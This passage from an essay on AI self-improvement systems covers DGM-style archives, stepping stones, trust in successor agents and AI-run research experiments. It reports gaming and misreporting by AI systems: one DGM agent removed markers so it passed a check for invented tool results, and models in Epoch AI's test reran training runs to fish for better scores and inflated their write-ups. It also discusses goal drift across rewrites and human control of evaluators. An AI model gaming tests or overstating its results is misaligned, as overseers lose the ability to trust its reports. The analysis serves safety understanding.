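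| Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) | The model o1, whose proposal the agent carries out | The agent's code, a failed attempt and the hidden tests | The child must still edit code, and its score then affects how often it becomes a parent | Models, diagnosis, search loop, benchmarks |
| Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines | A language model | One failed attempt, or in the Mendel version usually two attempts to compare | Test results pooled across an agent's family | Models, search loop, benchmarks |
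| Hyperagents | A meta agent that can rewrite itself | The code, earlier results, the rounds left and notes from earlier generations | The task agent's score | Model, evaluator, usually the parent-selection rule |
| Statistical Gödel machine | Any search method | Depends on the method | A statistical test on fresh data | Evaluator, test data, limit on risk |

Hyperagents' proposer has much more information than FunSearch's and can change much more. But people still choose the evaluator in every implemented system in the table.

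### Are the proposals blind?

Campbell originally called a trial blind if it was no more likely to be right than wrong, and language-model proposals usually aren't blind in that sense. FunSearch's model got further in its first thousand calls than random edits did in a million, even without being given the function's purpose. This shows that the model can propose edits worth trying. Predicting which of those edits will work is a separate skill, and there is weaker evidence that the model has it.

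Suppose one random edit in 10,000 improves a program, compared with one in ten of a model's edits. The model then makes the search a thousand times shorter. But if it can't predict which of its edits will help, the system still needs ten tests on average to find an improvement. Researchers could measure this ability by having the model estimate, before each test, how likely the edit is to help. If the estimates are accurate, edits rated at 80% should succeed about 80% of the time, and those rated at 10% should mostly fail.

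The DGM's results are not encouraging for deliberate self-redesign. Although o1 was given even the hidden tests, almost half of the resulting child agents could no longer edit code. Rong He's simulation also reached about the same final score with edits that had no effect on average, so selection could account for most of the measured gain. However, the language model that ranked SIFT's agents by reading their code picked a better agent than the search scores did. This was a single search, but it suggests that a model can sometimes identify a better agent from its code when noisy test scores do not.

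Neither skill is enough to predict where an edit will lead several generations later. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments, even an agent's measured score was only weakly related to how well its best descendant did. A guess made before any testing would probably not be a much better predictor.

Nearly all these proposals are blind in Campbell's later sense, which requires only that nobody knows in advance whether a trial will succeed. Campbell would also have traced the model's foresight to earlier selection, because the model learned from code that programmers had tested and kept. If so, its foresight should be least reliable for changes unlike anything in that code. Changes to an agent can be like this. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that works well in one setup but may confuse the agent in another.

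### Stanley, Lehman and Clune on stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal. One of their examples comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which variants to develop further. Stanley bred a picture of a car from another user's picture of an alien face, which nobody looking for a car would have chosen, and the face's eyes became the car's wheels.

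*Abandoning Objectives* (2011) also tested the idea, using a simulated robot in mazes with dead ends near the exit. A search that rewarded the robot for ending up near the exit solved the hardest maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which rewarded it for ending up somewhere new, solved it in 39.

Clune and the rest of the DGM team apply the argument to AI itself, pointing out that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, built on decades of work on recurrent networks and attention. A designer who makes only changes with a predicted benefit won't build a part that looks useless now, even if the next useful version of an AI depends on it. The DGM gives nearly every archived agent some chance of selection, so the team says any path to improvement "remains feasible given sufficient compute". That condition matters because testing agents takes a lot of compute.

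The examples are weaker evidence against a well-informed designer. The maze search changed a neural network at random and measured only the distance to the exit, while anyone with a map could have planned the route. Picbreeder's users picked pictures that interested them, and an interesting picture is one that someone expects to be worth developing. Zhang and colleagues note that recent work uses language models in place of this human sense of what is interesting, so the method already relies on some foresight.

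The experiments on code don't favor archives either, since searches that ignored the score when choosing programs to build on did about as well as ShinkaEvolve. Defenders of archives can reply that a language model already supplies a kind of archive, because its training data contains decades of programs, including methods that were worse than their rivals when first written. A short search can use these stepping stones without having to find them. If so, archives should help most on problems where there is little useful human work to draw on, and in searches longer than a $20 budget allows. Nobody has yet run the controlled comparison that would settle this.

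### Yudkowsky on evolution and insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, takes almost the opposite view of what trial and error can teach a designer. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) calculates how slowly natural selection works. A new gene that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes an average of 768 generations in a population of 100,000.

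A human engineer can copy a good idea immediately, and can change several parts together by imagining the finished machine. In the sorting example near the beginning, an engineer would write the sort and the sweep together and never need the slow program B.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for making new rules. It soon stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thinks it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. On this view, a system with such insight could gain far more from access to its own code.

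Schmidhuber explained EURISKO's limits differently in 1987. According to Ren and colleagues, he emphasized that the program depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand. The program had no reliable way to identify on its own which changes had helped.

The two explanations predict different outcomes for today's systems, which have far more general knowledge than EURISKO. If EURISKO lacked insight, today's systems should keep improving. If it lacked reliable feedback, they should stall once their tests no longer separate better changes from worse ones. Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and its developers suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluator were the cause. Wen and colleagues also name feedback quality as a central constraint on self-improvement, along with independent validation and interference between separate updates. I don't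 think this is decisive for Schmidhuber's explanation, because a scaffold around an unchanging model may simply run out of useful changes.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic also matters less for an archive than for biology. A better program doesn't have to spread through 100,000 rivals, because the system can immediately pick it as the next parent. A language model also often changes several parts of a program in one edit. The argument about foresight is harder to dismiss. It concerns designers more capable than today's, so the failures of current models don't refute it, but this also makes it difficult to test.

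### Can an agent trust its successor?

An agent that redesigns itself has to consider whether a change could alter its goals, as well as whether the change works. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore needs some general reason to trust the successor.

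Passing tests is a weak reason to trust a successor. Suppose one successor's goal is to fix bugs and another's is only to pass the tests that check for bugs. The two behave identically until there is an easier way to pass than fixing the bug, which may happen after testing has ended. The DGM's agent 114 got a perfect score on a check for invented tool results after its code had removed the markers that would have revealed them.

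Small risks also add up over a long series of rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that the goals stay intact through 1,000 rewrites is only 37%. Testing can't easily rule out risks this small. To show with 95% confidence that a successor misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of situation they thought to include.

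Proof is also difficult here because the Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about a successor that reasons as it does, and nobody has a formal definition of a goal such as being honest with users. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but they study proofs because these offer the best formal model available.

A more practical answer is to have people make the decision instead of the agent. If they control the evaluator and can delete a whole lineage, the old agent doesn't need to establish that the new one is trustworthy. Most of the systems in the table also don't change the model's weights, so a rewrite can't retrain whatever goals the model has, although AFlow's loss of refusals shows that a new workflow can still change how the model behaves. This protection may not last. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own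 training scripts and train new models, in which case people would also have to judge changes to the weights.

### Combining proof, prediction and testing

One system can use all three methods, because they suit different changes.

| Change | Suitable method | Remaining uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A faster subroutine with an exact specification | Prove that its results are the same, then time it | Whether the specification was right |
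| A new tool, prompt or workflow | Test it on fresh tasks | Behaviour that the tasks don't cover |
| A new way to train a model | Predict from small runs, then test at full size | Whether the small runs are a good guide |
| A new evaluator or goal | Human judgement, helped by all three | Whether people have chosen what they really want |

Prediction can save money even when it is unreliable. Suppose an agent has 100 possible changes, ten of them improvements, and each test costs $350. Testing everything costs $35,000, or $3,500 per improvement. If a model ranks the changes and puts six of the improvements in its top 20, testing only those 20 costs $7,000, or about $1,170 per improvement. The search misses the other four improvements and may also miss stepping stones, which a forecast of the immediate score would rank low. Also testing a few low-ranked changes would keep some of an archive's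 variety and still cost much less than testing everything.

Testing can also continue after the system adopts a change. Ren and colleagues mention the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and others developed in the 1990s to undo self-modifications that don't lead to more reward in the long run. At certain moments, the system calculates its average reward since each change it has kept. This average has to be higher for each change than for the one before it. If it isn't, the system undoes the latest change and checks again.

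Suppose an agent has earned 500 points in 100 hours, an average of 5 an hour. It made change A at hour 40 and has earned 360 points since, or 6 an hour. It made change B at hour 80 and has earned 100 points since, or 5 an hour. The system undoes B because the agent has earned less per hour since B than since A. It keeps A because 6 is more than the overall average of 5. The system can undo the wrong change if the tasks happen to get harder, and the method works only when the system can reverse a change before it does lasting damage.

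### AI systems that plan research

AI companies also use models to plan AI research, which is closer to deliberate redesign than editing one program at a time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested how well models do this alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

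GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% without counting how much the method slowed down training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were, so the people who ran the test had to check every claim. This experiment shows why the proposer shouldn't decide what to keep, a decision that the archive systems leave to a separate evaluator.

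The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. One, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. The other, Fable 5.1, rightly tried SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments, just as a hill-climbing algorithm discards a stepping stone. An archive would at least have kept the attempt. These results are early and cover a single target method, and Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

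The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Many benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that a computer can check.

Progress on checkable tasks is very fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation organization METR, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This length doubled every four months in METR's original tests, and the update finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable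 Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff judged none useful. People still design the evaluator in all the archive systems in the table, and this may be one of the last jobs they can hand over.

People and models working together seem to be achieving much more than models alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the comparison period for this estimate is March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as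 fast, so progress that would take a year without it takes about seven months.

That would be a far larger effect than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in training Gemini, but outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz expects the acceleration to continue, but concedes that the public models alone could also be explained by one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace.

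The estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's result. A model that can't carry out a research project alone can still save time for people who know which projects to pursue. At Anthropic, people may be supplying much of the judgement that the models lacked in Epoch AI's test.

Google DeepMind has also begun to hand over some of these decisions to AI agents. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on the company's podcast on 19 November that agents control part of the computing power for developing future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. Faisal (2026) adds in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents choose experiments, manage budgets and carry out the work. Kavukcuoglu said that a full loop, in which AI develops one generation of models after another without people, is still far off. Google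 hasn't disclosed how much of the computing power the agents control or how much they have contributed to recent models.

Ten days later, Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's progress, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. Here the term includes any AI that helps scientists design, train or debug its successors, which is much broader than Wen and colleagues' definition. DeepMind's safety thresholds are also stricter than this usage. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which FutureSearch quotes, lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

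According to Faisal, DeepMind doesn't reward the agents' written reasoning during training, so that people can read what an agent intends before it acts. Reading the reasoning proved useful in Epoch AI's experiment. The models' write-ups barely mentioned the repeated runs or left them out, but their reasoning transcripts showed that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores.
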